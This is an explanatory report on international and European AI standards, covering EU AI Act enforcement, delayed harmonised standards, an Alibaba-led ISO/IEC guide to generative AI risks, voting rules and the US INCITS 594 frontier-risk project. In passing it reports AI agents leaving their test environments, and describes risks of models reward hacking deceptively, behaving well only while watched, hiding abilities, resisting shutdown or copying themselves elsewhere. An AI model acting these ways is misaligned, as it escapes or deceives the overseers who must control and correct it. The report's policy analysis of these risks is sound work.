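Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards and, in serious cases, have a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office may test a model itself when a company's information is insufficient or the office's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. Access can extend to source code.

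Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission says its first choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which it had held for a year before enforcement began. According to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, it has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, which the experts behind the safety chapter had recommended. The Commission has opened inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that left their test environments, and these will show how much it is willing to do when talks are not enough.

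### Why Europe is writing its own standards

JTC 21's harmonised standards support the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or an AI component that keeps a machine from injuring its operator. The ten areas in which the European Commission has requested standards, listed in its *General FAQ*, are all for high-risk systems and include risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model is responsible for how the tool treats applicants, while the model's developer is responsible for dangers the model could create across the whole market.

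The Commission prefers international standards where they fit the law, but found that some important ones did not. Its main example is ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, whose goals and definitions don't match the quality management system that the Act requires. Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre made the related objection in 2024 that ISO/IEC's approach to risk starts from an organisation's objectives, while the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

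For example, a bank that uses AI to screen job applicants might worry most about lawsuits and bad publicity when managing its own risks, and give little weight to a flaw that nobody would notice. But the Act requires the bank to look for harm to rejected applicants, even those who would never find out or complain.

European and international bodies still share much of the work. Agreements between them, such as the Vienna agreement between CEN and ISO, let Europe adopt an ISO text in full. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that ISO/IEC 42001 was out for comment as a European standard. It would exist alongside EN 18286, the new European text written to meet the Act's requirements. ISO and IEC were also leading joint projects on logging (automatic records of what a system does), the robustness of neural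 networks and tests of language software.

Most of the European texts were still drafts in July 2026, when Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed them:

| Document | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted July 2026, in force October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
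| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 and -3 | Transparency; human oversight | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development, after the Commission asked for improvements in 2025 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | In development |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development |

The dates come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, and from the drafts themselves, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1* (2026). Companies that follow a published standard benefit from the presumption of conformity only after the Commission has checked the text against the Act and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

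### The Chinese-led data standard

Fan Kefeng said that EU bodies had adopted a Chinese-led standard but did not name the bodies. This account can now be compared with the European list. People's Daily Overseas Edition identifies the standard, which sets out how to manage data quality throughout the data's life, as part 4 of a series on data quality for analytics and machine learning.

The Luxembourg data sheet lists that series, ISO/IEC 5259, among the international standards, and lists a separate draft on datasets, prEN 18284, under European work. CEN and CENELEC may well have adopted the Chinese-led text too, since such adoptions are common and the sheet names only five of JTC 21's 18 published documents. Adoption would make the text a European standard, but not a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

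According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the only harmonised standard published by that update was the one on quality management. The Chinese-led standard therefore gave companies no presumption of conformity. Fan's claim may be true in the looser sense that European experts consult the text or that companies use it to organise their data work, which would still be an example of shared practice.

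The separate European draft does not show that Europe rejected the text because of its origin. JTC 21 also wrote its own quality management standard alongside ISO/IEC 42001, for a legal reason unrelated to China. People's Daily reports that China holds talks with the European AI standards committee on regulation, testing and methods.

### The delay and the postponement

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. JTC 21 missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard about 38 months after the request. That is close to ISO and IEC's usual 36-month limit, so it is not unusual for a standards committee. The original timetable allowed less than two years for ten subjects, which was very optimistic.

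ETUC reported that Commission representatives at a November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. About 200 people from 22 European countries had registered for the meeting, but drafting a test for bias takes much more work than attending. The risk management group alone was dealing with more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions.

A deadline in European law led CEN and CENELEC to agree to an exceptional shortcut in October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft that passes its enquiry can skip the final vote, and that the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. The law firm CMS reported that a small group would also finish the most delayed drafts, and that several committee members feared the changes would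 undermine consensus. The shortcut could also weaken safety, because if an engineer finds a weak test during the enquiry, the committee may publish it anyway and fix it later.

The shortcut did not prevent a delay to the high-risk rules. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie their start to the availability of standards and other support. Legislators replaced that link with fixed dates, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and by a year to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

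The regulation did not postpone the systemic-risk duties. It banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent and gave the AI Office more authority over products that developers build on their own models. It also relaxed some requirements. For example, companies must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. The main loss of protection comes from the delay, since someone whose job application a biased system rejects in early 2027 will not have the protections they would have had under the original timetable.

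### What caused the postponement

The best-documented cause of the delay is that the standards were late. In the regulation, legislators blame missing standards and guidance, and member states' slowness in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Either problem could have forced a delay even if the EU had no foreign rivals. The law firm Cooley adds that companies and member states had complained about the pace of implementation while the standards were unavailable. The companies were right that they lacked a clear way to show compliance, though they also had an interest in getting more time.

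Fear of falling behind in AI made a delay easier to support. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that supporters of the changes spoke of simplification, lighter burdens and "protecting Europe's competitiveness". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but complains that the changes were more cosmetic than real and mainly bought time. Concern about competitiveness probably affected the choice of remedy. The Act allowed the Commission to fill the gap with its own temporary specifications, but a long postponement suited governments that already thought the rules were too heavy.

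The case that American pressure caused the delay is weaker. American officials had attacked European regulation, as Vice President Vance did in Paris in February 2025. But if the US government had determined the outcome, the most natural concession would have been on the systemic-risk duties for general-purpose models, because American companies make most of the models covered. The EU kept those duties on schedule and delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which also weigh heavily on European employers and manufacturers. American technology companies sell high-risk systems too and will benefit from the delay, so their lobbying may have contributed. That would be company influence rather than government pressure, and European firms wanted much the same thing.

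It is harder to judge whether rivalry weakened the standards themselves. JTC 21 keeps its working drafts confidential, so outsiders cannot compare versions to see which delegation removed a requirement. The secrecy also worries the European Ombudsman, who in November pressed the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

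Europe competes for influence over standards. The European Commission says in its FAQ that harmonised standards will position the EU to set global benchmarks for trustworthy AI. A programme the Commission promotes has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts, partly so that they can take leading roles in international bodies. The funding did not get Europe's own standards finished on time, but it may eventually improve the safety content of ISO/IEC texts if the experts bring the Act's concern for affected people to that work.

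### No standard yet for systemic risk

The Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the European Parliamentary Research Service found that the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. The Commission points developers to the Code, which it considers a comparable tool. Following the Code helps a company demonstrate compliance but does not give it a presumption of conformity. The 2026 regulation confirmed this and removed the Commission's power to approve codes through an implementing act, a formal legal decision, because codes have only limited legal effect.

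For frontier AI, the Code's speed gives it a large advantage over a standard. Its drafters finished in nine months and proposed reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Roberts and Ziosi advise leaving the newest testing methods to faster institutions, which supports the choice of a code over a standard.

The drafters could work quickly partly because no national delegations had to agree. The Commission appointed the lead drafters, who considered comments but did not need approval from the United States, China or even the EU's own standards bodies. The drafters hope their chapter will become a starting point for global standards, and CSET thinks it may indicate what the world will come to expect of frontier developers. But Chinese experts who had no part in negotiating the chapter have less reason to promote it at home, even if its tests are sensible.

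The Code's preamble recognises that developers may be able to rely on international standards where these cover the same topics. If ISO and IEC produced a rigorous standard for catastrophic risk, a developer could use it to meet part of the Code without waiting for JTC 21 to write a European version.

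## An Alibaba-led ISO/IEC guide to the risks of generative AI

Developers might eventually use ISO/IEC TS 25568, an international guide to the risks of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content), in this way. China proposed the guide, an engineer at the Chinese technology company Alibaba leads the project, and SC 42's American secretariat sent it out for a vote. Early drafts cover weapons, cyberattacks and models that people cannot control. The guide is unfinished, but its progress so far helps test the common claim that international committees can agree only on the safety rules their most reluctant member will accept.

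### From Chinese proposal to committee draft

SC 42 normally shares its working papers only with members, but India's national body has put some of them online. The earliest dated form for this project, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), is from 8 April 2024 and lists the Standardization Administration of China as the proposer. By 26 June, an outline of the guide was circulating in a planning group under WG 3, SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, which has an Irish convenor.

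The form that went to a vote in October, ISO/IEC's *Information technology -- Artificial Intelligence -- Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), lists SC 42 itself as the proposer. The contact is Heather Benko, who manages the committee at ANSI, and An Qing of Alibaba is the proposed project leader on both forms. ANSI's role was administrative. A secretariat distributes every proposal regardless of who wrote it, so the filing is not evidence that the United States supported the project. The change of proposer may still have helped, because delegations were now voting on a project from their own committee rather than one from Beijing.

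The vote ran from 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025. ISO and IEC do not publish the count, but the project went ahead, so it must have received enough votes and offers of experts. DIN, the German national body, opened a matching project on 12 February. ISO/IEC registered the guide for drafting on 21 July 2025. National bodies received the committee draft on 8 May 2026, according to the ISO/IEC entry in Serbia's standards catalogue.

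The committee draft was more than eight months late. The proposal scheduled a first meeting for five days after the vote closed and a committee draft by 20 August 2025. Nearly six months of the delay came before registration, and the drafting then took between nine and ten months instead of seven. The planned publication date of January 2027 now looks very tight, because the committee has to deal with comments on the draft and hold another vote. Nothing in this timetable suggests that rivalry sped up the guide.

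### What the drafts count as a risk

The first risk in the proposal is that easy access to knowledge could help people without specialised training cause harm, with "CBRN knowledge" and malware as examples. The proposal also lists false answers, unethical content, leaks of sensitive information, copyright infringement, attacks through malicious prompts, and the manipulation of people who rely too heavily on AI. It pairs five of the nine risks with a benefit. Easy access to knowledge, for instance, also makes researchers more productive.

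The outline that ISO sent out with the ballot has more detail, organised under eight objectives. It differs from the proposal on several risks:

| Risk | Proposal | Outline |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Easier access to CBRN knowledge | The same, under the aim of "no catastrophic threat" |
| Cyberattacks | Malware | Hacking, malware, phishing, and finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Manipulation | Over-reliance on AI | Deception, emotional attachment, addiction and encouragement of self-harm |
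| Loss of control | Not listed | "Uncontrollable model autonomy" |
| False content | Hallucination | Hallucination and disinformation, with a call to follow "mainstream social values" |
| Jobs | Some may become redundant | Not listed |

The passage on loss of control gives two examples. The first is deceptive reward hacking. Developers often train a model by rewarding answers that people approve of, and the model may learn to behave well only while people are watching. The second is "auto-induced distributional shift", in which a model changes the inputs it will later receive. For example, a news app rewarded for clicks could make readers angrier because angry readers click more predictably. The guide also warns of "value lock-in", the danger that AI will entrench the values of one group or period.

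This was a broader view of danger than Alibaba had presented shortly before. *Exploration & Practice on Generative AI Governance* (Deng, 2024), a presentation on the company's approach, concentrated on personal data, illegal or false content, and software weaknesses. Catastrophic harm and uncontrollable autonomy were added between February and June 2024, possibly by Alibaba's own staff or by a foreign member of the planning group. The June outline replaced an earlier one, so the group may already have made changes by then.

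Some of the new wording came from a draft guide to generative AI risks that NIST published in April 2024. The outline shares distinctive phrases with it, including "emotional entanglement between humans and GAI systems" and "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content". A Chinese-led text had thus borrowed part of a US government list of hazards within about two months. Borrowing is easier than negotiating, but a drafter who saw the project mainly as a contest with the United States would have had little reason to do it.

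The April and October forms list the same risks in almost the same words. The outline also kept its passages on weapons and autonomy from June to October. So the proposal lost no safety content as it changed from a Chinese project into a committee one. However, the April form contains meeting dates for January 2025, which suggests that somebody revised it after the date at the top.

The outline is much weaker on what to do about these risks. It leaves blank the clauses on how likely and how serious each risk is, how to treat it and which controls to use. That is normal for an outline, but the guide's usefulness will depend on how those clauses are filled in. A developer who knows that a model might help someone make a nerve agent still needs to know which test to run and what result should stop a release.

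Where the outline gives instructions, they are vague. One is that generated knowledge "shall fully consider its influence on societal safety and stability". Knowledge can't consider anything, and the outline doesn't specify who should. In ISO and IEC texts, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and guides normally contain recommendations. If the committee changes "shall" to "should", the text will look softer, but the change will be a matter of house style.

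Only members may read the committee draft of May 2026, so outsiders cannot compare it with the outline. The draft's published scope is the same as in 2024 and doesn't name any particular risk. In November 2026, according to Xinhua, China's market regulator described the guide as a response to "common risks such as deepfakes and model 'poisoning'". The committee may have dropped the passages on weapons, but it is equally possible that an official at a press conference chose examples the public would recognise.

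### How many countries can block a draft

Under the ISO/IEC rules, a Technical Specification such as this one needs the approval of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote. Abstentions do not count. If n countries vote, the smallest number of objections that can block the text is

b = ⌊n/3⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. SC 42 had 45 participating countries when Roberts and Ziosi counted them. If all 45 vote, b = 15 + 1 = 16. If seven abstain, 38 votes remain, and b = 12 + 1 = 13.

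A full International Standard must pass the same test, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be negative. With 45 votes cast, 12 negative votes would block it. Observers' votes count in this second test, so if ten observers also voted in favour, blocking the standard would take 14 negative votes out of 55.

Starting a project also takes a two-thirds majority, and in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five participating countries must promise to send experts. At the committee draft stage, the leadership looks for consensus and may treat a two-thirds majority as sufficient if consensus is in doubt.

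The United States and China have one vote each, so either would need 15 allies to block the guide in a full vote. To push a text through, China would need 29 other countries to vote for it. Europe comes closest to being able to block or pass a text alone because many EU members take part in SC 42, but they do not reliably vote together. On one proposal in October 2024, Germany objected, Austria and Luxembourg abstained, and France did neither.

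A government still has other ways to influence the result. Its experts can keep raising technical objections that the committee has to answer, and its diplomats can lobby friendly countries. Abstentions make this easier because each one reduces the number of votes opponents need. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said members from poorer countries often abstained because they had taken little part in the work.

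### Who objected in October 2024

SC 42 meets in full twice a year and records which countries object to its decisions. ISO/IEC's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 34 resolutions from a meeting in Versailles that October. Nine drew objections, and the committee passed all nine. Britain objected six times, the United States four times, Australia and Germany twice each, and France and Japan once each, while China did not object to any.

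Most of the disagreement was over which new projects to put to a vote:

| Proposed project | Editor's country | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Describing machine-learning models | China | Britain, United States |
| Removing personal details from training data | India | United States |
| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | India | Australia, Britain, United States |
| Template for documenting ethical implications | South Korea | Britain, Germany |
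| Framework for human-machine teaming | Japan | None |
| Data quality of generative AI output | India | Australia, Britain, Germany, United States |

The other four objections, one each on four resolutions, concerned three timetables and the registration of a Korean-edited report on data.

The resolutions do not give the objectors' reasons, and six proposals are a small sample. Still, rivalry with China explains the pattern poorly. Three of the four American objections were to Indian-edited projects, and Britain joined the United States in three of the four. At the previous meeting, the United States objected to a Korean-edited project on lightweight AI but not to one with a Chinese and an American editor, according to ISO/IEC's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024).

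The proposal on reliability is the closest of the six to safety content, and the three countries that opposed it were close allies. They may have thought it was premature or duplicated other work, but they were not competing with India for control of AI.

Despite American and British opposition, the Chinese-edited project on describing models was in development by July 2025, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025), which covers the Chinese committee that mirrors SC 42. The Versailles resolutions do not include the Alibaba-led guide. ISO/IEC had registered it under a different number on 6 October, the day before the meeting began, so the committee may have approved the ballot by another route.

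China's lack of recorded objections could mean that its delegates were satisfied, or that they preferred to argue in the working groups, where nobody publishes a list of objectors.

### Does consensus produce the lowest common denominator?

The claim that consensus yields only the weakest acceptable text holds only if any major power can block a text, the powers disagree about which dangers belong in it, and the committee settles disagreements by deleting the disputed passage.

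The voting rules and the Versailles record are strong evidence that a large country cannot stop a text by objecting alone. It does have bargaining power, because committee leaders prefer to satisfy a large country whose companies might otherwise ignore the standard.

The powers also disagree less than the claim requires, since their own guidance already overlaps on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Conflict is more likely over the outline's requirement that AI output follow "mainstream social values and objective laws". In China that could be used to justify political censorship, so a Western delegation would have good reason to oppose it. Removing the phrase from the final text would not weaken the guide's safety content.

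A committee can settle a dispute over a list of risks by including everything the delegations ask for, which may be easier than deleting what they disagree on. Suppose the American delegation wants the guide to cover weapons and cyberattacks, the Chinese want weapons and false content, and the Europeans want weapons and discrimination. If the committee kept only what everyone had asked for, the guide would cover weapons alone. Including all four risks would give each delegation what it wanted and demand little of the others, since the guide is voluntary. The Alibaba-led outline, which became a long list as it gained risks from several traditions, looks much more like the second kind of compromise.

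A delegation can ignore a listed hazard that it considers unimportant, but its companies may have to pay for a recommended test, especially if customers or regulators later insist on it. The pressure to weaken the text should therefore be greatest in the clauses on tests and controls, which the drafters left blank. The lowest-common-denominator claim could hold for those clauses even if it is wrong about the list of risks.

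Roberts and Ziosi's 50 interviews give the claim some support. They deliberately chose people with different positions, including committee members, staff of competing bodies, and people in government and business who use standards. They used bias in language models as their case study. Interviewees generally thought that international standards could help, but they worried that adoption is low, procedures are slow, committees struggle with questions of value, and some groups can't afford to take part.

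The difficulty of agreeing on values comes closest to the lowest-common-denominator claim. Committee members have to present their disagreements as technical ones, which works for the size of a screw thread but not for what counts as fair treatment. One international report on bias avoided the problem by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy and not dealing directly with fairness. This is a kind of dilution, because a recruitment model can accurately predict which applicants past managers would have hired and still be unfair to women if those managers were.

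Fairness is an unusually hard case, though, because countries have different laws about it, whereas no government thinks private individuals should be free to make nerve agents. The study also was not about rivalry between the United States and China, and Roberts and Ziosi did not trace changes from draft to draft. ISO paid for the research, although many of the findings are unflattering to it.

Their interviewees said that openness slows the work because newcomers who could not attend regularly would reopen questions the committee had nearly settled. One participant thought it took more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, longer than this guide had been in drafting when the committee draft came out.

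### Company interests and house rules

Companies may weaken safety content more than governments do. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology firms work through several national committees at once. If so, a company that persuaded five committees to object would have five votes, which is more than any government can cast and nearly a third of the 16 needed to block the guide.

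One passage in the outline fits this explanation well. The drafters argue that malicious users are hard to manage "on the generative model layer" and that platforms and service providers should manage them. They consider it unreasonable to hold any single party accountable for what malicious users do. Their table assigns responsibility for malicious use to AI providers and regulators, but not to the companies that develop the underlying models.

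A company that runs a chatbot can notice that one user keeps asking about pathogens and close the account. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot see who is using them. But developers can remove dangerous material from the training data and train the model to refuse, and they can do this better than any downstream service provider. For that reason, the EU's Code requires developers to assess and reduce such risks.

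Alibaba develops Qwen, one of the most widely used families of open-weight models, so it would benefit from a text that places fewer duties on developers. However, its large cloud business would take on some of those duties. American and European publishers of open-weight models have the same interest in the passage as Alibaba. If the passage stays in the final guide, it will most likely be because companies from several countries found it convenient.

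That is only one passage in an early outline, though it suits Alibaba, which leads the guide. The interviews show that companies have the means to influence standards, but neither the interviews nor the public papers on this guide document a case in which a company had a particular safeguard removed. There is even less evidence against governments, and the public part of the guide's history shows no sign that one weakened it.

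Low participation by companies can also weaken a text. Firms such as OpenAI, which interviewees described as largely absent, know more than almost anyone about testing frontier models. Without them, the clauses on controls may lack detail because the drafters don't know what to write. ISO/IEC 42119-8, a testing standard led by Singapore, may fill part of the gap.

Editors also cut content to comply with ISO/IEC's own rules. Slides about SC 42's projects, which ISO/IEC circulated in October 2024, show that editors removed a reference to self-assessment and third-party audits from one text to preserve "CA neutrality". Under this rule on conformity assessment (CA), a standard should not dictate who checks compliance. An outsider who saw only the two versions might suspect that a government or company had resisted audits.

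### How many of China's 78 standards concern safety

The Chinese regulator counts the Alibaba-led guide among its achievements, but it did not say how many of its 78 international AI standards concern safety. Some of the 49 standards for particular sectors may include safety rules, for instance for factory robots, but the regulator presents these standards as a way to spread the use of AI. The other 29 cover subjects including data governance, human-computer interaction, and security and trustworthiness. Even if a third of those 29 were about safety, that would be only about an eighth of the 78.

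The figure of 78 is also hard to reconcile with an earlier count. In July 2025, SESEC reported that the international group of China's mirror committee had led six published standards and submitted two proposals. The proposals discussed at that meeting were the Alibaba-led guide and the project on describing models, and only the guide is mainly about safety. Most of the 78 must have come from other committees, from the following 16 months, or from a looser definition of leading. Because the regulator refers to "development", its count could also include unpublished texts.

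In 2024, the Chinese government aimed to take part in more than 20 international AI standards by 2026, according to Shenzhen Daily's *China to set 50 new standards* (2024). A total of 78 is almost four times that target. A target based on the number of standards gives officials a reason to propose many short documents on easy subjects, because a difficult guide to catastrophic risk counts no more than a glossary.

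The regulator also called the guide the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI, and said that China had developed it jointly with several countries. The claim of joint development is plausible, since the rules required at least five countries to send experts. The claim to be first is plausible within SC 42, where the form dates from April 2024, but being first is little evidence of quality.

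At least one other Chinese-led text, ISO/IEC TS 8200, clearly concerns safety. It is a specification on keeping automated AI systems under control, and its editor comes from China. In April 2024 SC 42 agreed without objection that its guide to human oversight, which has a Japanese editor, would extend TS 8200.

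## Catastrophic risk in formal standards and the American INCITS 594 project

TS 8200 is the closest thing to a published international standard on loss of control. It covers how an operator observes an automated system's state and takes over from it, which helps as long as the system hands over control as designed. The main ISO/IEC standards for managing AI include no test for whether a model hides its abilities, resists shutdown, or can help someone kill large numbers of people. In June 2026, the American committee INCITS began work on a standard for the risks of frontier AI.

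### What the published standards require

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model to hospitals, which use it to draft letters and summarise patients' records. The model could also help a novice grow a dangerous virus, but nobody at the company knows this.

The hospitals would most likely ask for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. This standard sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routine checks a company uses to run its AI work. The company must assess and treat its risks, assess how its systems affect people and society, audit itself and fix any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any of them out.

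The assessment of effects on people comes closest to covering the virus problem, because it must include foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. But the company decides what is foreseeable. It might list a nurse who relies on a wrong summary and a clerk who pastes records into the wrong chat. It must also define how it will check that the model works, and could choose to test for accuracy, bias and data leaks. If a well-informed auditor asked about biological weapons, the company could add a paragraph judging the risk to be low and still get its certificate without running a test, because the standard does not prescribe such a test or a result that would stop a release.

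ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, applies ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, to AI. It is guidance, so it has no requirements to certify against. A company using it decides which consequences matter to it, looks for risks, estimates them, compares them with its criteria and acts on those that are too high. INCITS adopted the text unchanged as an American standard, and any organisation can adapt it to its own context (INCITS, 2023).

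*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) notes that 23894 recommends that organisations collect and review public information about comparable systems on the market. Following this recommendation might reveal a catastrophic risk. An employee who did so properly in 2026 would soon find other developers' published tests of whether their models can help with biological weapons, and would have good reason to run one. A less careful company could go through the same steps and list only a few business risks.

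ISO 31000 defines risk in terms of an organisation's own objectives, an approach the European Commission's researchers objected to. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which tells standards writers how to deal with safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives Guide 51 priority for frontier AI because the guide focuses on protecting people.

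Functional safety is the engineering of protective functions that have to work when needed, such as a sensor that stops a robot arm when a person steps too close. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses using AI inside such functions, using conventional functions to guard AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to design protective functions. It is a Technical Report, so it too contains no requirements to conform to. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification with requirements, is meant to follow it.

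If the hospital supplier's model controlled an infusion pump, an engineer could add a simple limiter, with no AI in it, that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum, whatever the model does. Keeping the safeguard separate from the system it restrains is a good principle for loss of control in general. It is easy to apply to a pump, which stays in one place and has one obvious dangerous action, but much harder to apply to a model that can copy itself to another company's servers. Functional safety offers even less protection against misuse, because a model that correctly answers a question about growing a virus has not malfunctioned.

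The hospital supplier could therefore follow all these documents and never test for the dangerous capability. The documents' age explains much of this gap. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues write that 23894 and 42001 mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and that committees largely developed them before general-purpose models became prominent. They also find that scientists still lack a stable consensus on frontier risks. A committee of close allies working at the same time would probably have left the same gap.

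### Company frameworks compared with ISO standards

Developers began to address this gap themselves in late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frontier safety frameworks. A framework sets out which catastrophic risks a company will look for and what it will do if a model becomes too capable. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by leading AI developers, justifies the frameworks by arguing that conventional risk management may not be adequate for the most severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies published frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

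In October 2025, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, an Oxford-led group, compared five of these frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, with international risk standards. The standards included ISO 31000, 23894, Guide 51 and ISO 14971, which covers medical devices. The group excluded 42001 because risk management is only one part of it.

| Stage | Company frameworks | ISO and IEC standards |
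|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Capability thresholds, mostly described in words | Criteria based on likelihood and severity |
| Finding risks | A fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | A broad search that also records what nobody knows |
| Analysing risks | Model tests, with early signs that trigger deeper ones | Several methods, leading to an estimate of the risk |
| Deciding | Concrete options, such as "do not release" | Comparison with the criteria, recorded and validated |
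| Reducing risks | Specific safeguards, such as misuse filters | A justified plan, then a check on the remaining risk |

Under one of these frameworks, the hospital supplier would have tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, because that risk is on the list. It might still have missed a danger not on the list, which the broader search in the ISO standards would help find. Ziosi and colleagues also found that the frameworks have useful features that general risk standards rarely include, such as incident reporting and stress tests by outsiders. But most frameworks are vague about whether the people responsible for safety will get enough staff and money, which the standards require.

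The biggest weakness of the frameworks is that AI companies seldom explain their thresholds. Aviation limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, whereas AI companies mostly describe a scenario they want to avoid. Anthropic, which loosely modelled its levels on the American biosafety levels for laboratories, explains more than most, but a reader still cannot tell whether its level 4 for weapons represents the same amount of risk as its level 4 for automated AI research.

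Nor do the companies make clear how a test result translates into risk. In simplified form, the yearly harm that a model adds through misuse is

R = A × (p₁ − p₀) × H,

where A is the number of people who attempt an attack each year, p₀ and p₁ are their chances of success without and with the model, and H is the average harm of a successful attack. Tests give some information about p₁ − p₀. Suppose the model raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. If five people a year make an attempt, the model adds one successful attack a century. If 500 do, it adds one a year. The same test result is compatible with both, and nobody has a good estimate of A. Ziosi and colleagues are right to want the link spelled out, but a standard that demanded a single figure would get a lot of guesses presented as measurements. A range, with the assumptions stated, would be more honest.

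The formula also shows how rivalry could do damage. OpenAI and Microsoft both assess "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to a baseline. If a foreign competitor releases the weights of a model that helps with weapons, the baseline p₀ rises and the marginal risk of the next American model falls, although the world has become more dangerous. Two rivals could each justify a release by pointing to the other's last one. A standard could limit this by fixing the baseline, for example at what people could do without any general-purpose AI. None of the general ISO standards in the comparison does so.

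### INCITS 594

The American project is titled *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. In *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), published on 16 June, ANSI invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to help write the standard. It is to cover the whole process of managing risks from the most advanced general-purpose systems. ANSI gave advanced cyber and biological threats as examples of these risks. It did not mention loss of control, though Rohit Israni, who chairs the INCITS committee on AI, spoke of "increasingly autonomous and capable systems" in the same announcement.

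ANSI did not name a sponsor, but the Frontier Model Forum is the project's most visible supporter. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the project in the announcement and moderated a panel about it at ANSI's summit in Denver on 29 July, with speakers from NIST, Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley. The Forum had earlier offered NIST its member companies' expertise for a draft on AI testing, in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). This is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't establish that the Forum proposed the project or is writing the text.

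ANSI's draft summit programme, *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), calls the framework "newly approved" and says it draws on the risk processes that leading developers have published. This must mean that the project was approved, since ANSI was still looking for people to write the text six weeks earlier. Starting from the companies' documents will make the standard more concrete than 23894. It could also write their unexplained thresholds into a national standard, unless the committee addresses the criticisms in the Oxford-led comparison.

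ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026) reports that speakers at the event discussed how capability thresholds and threat modelling (working out how an attacker might use a system) can stand in for data that does not yet exist. The shortage of data is a real constraint. A tester who draws harmful requests at random needs about three million attempts without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a model's safeguards fail on fewer than one in a million, because (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when n ≈ 3 × 10⁶. Even that would not be enough, because real attackers don't choose their requests at random.

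The speakers also considered how abstract the wording should be if a standard is to last. The choice will probably decide whether INCITS 594 is worth having. A clause that tells developers to "assess biological risks by suitable methods" would never go out of date but would again excuse the hospital supplier, while one that names today's best test might be useless in a year. The committee could use the standard to require developers to test and to define in advance a result that stops a release, and leave the choice of test to a document that NIST or another body updates more often.

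INCITS had yet to write the text in June, and a consensus standard usually takes well over a year, so the project is probably still in drafting. ANSI did not mention a plan to submit the standard to ISO/IEC in its announcement or its report on the summit, so it is unclear whether INCITS intends to do so. Under the rules that NIST (2025) follows when it develops American National Standards, the notice that opens a project must include any intention to submit the text to ISO, IEC or their joint committee. Those rules reflect ANSI's general system, in which INCITS also works, so the project notice for INCITS 594 should include any such plan.

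Proposing INCITS 594 as an international standard later would be easy in practical terms. INCITS's *Standards Activity for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* explains that American experts take part in SC 42 through the same INCITS committee on AI. ANSI could also submit a finished national standard through the fast track that both sides used in the Wi-Fi dispute, though other countries would still have to vote for it.

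### Two early projects at ISO/IEC

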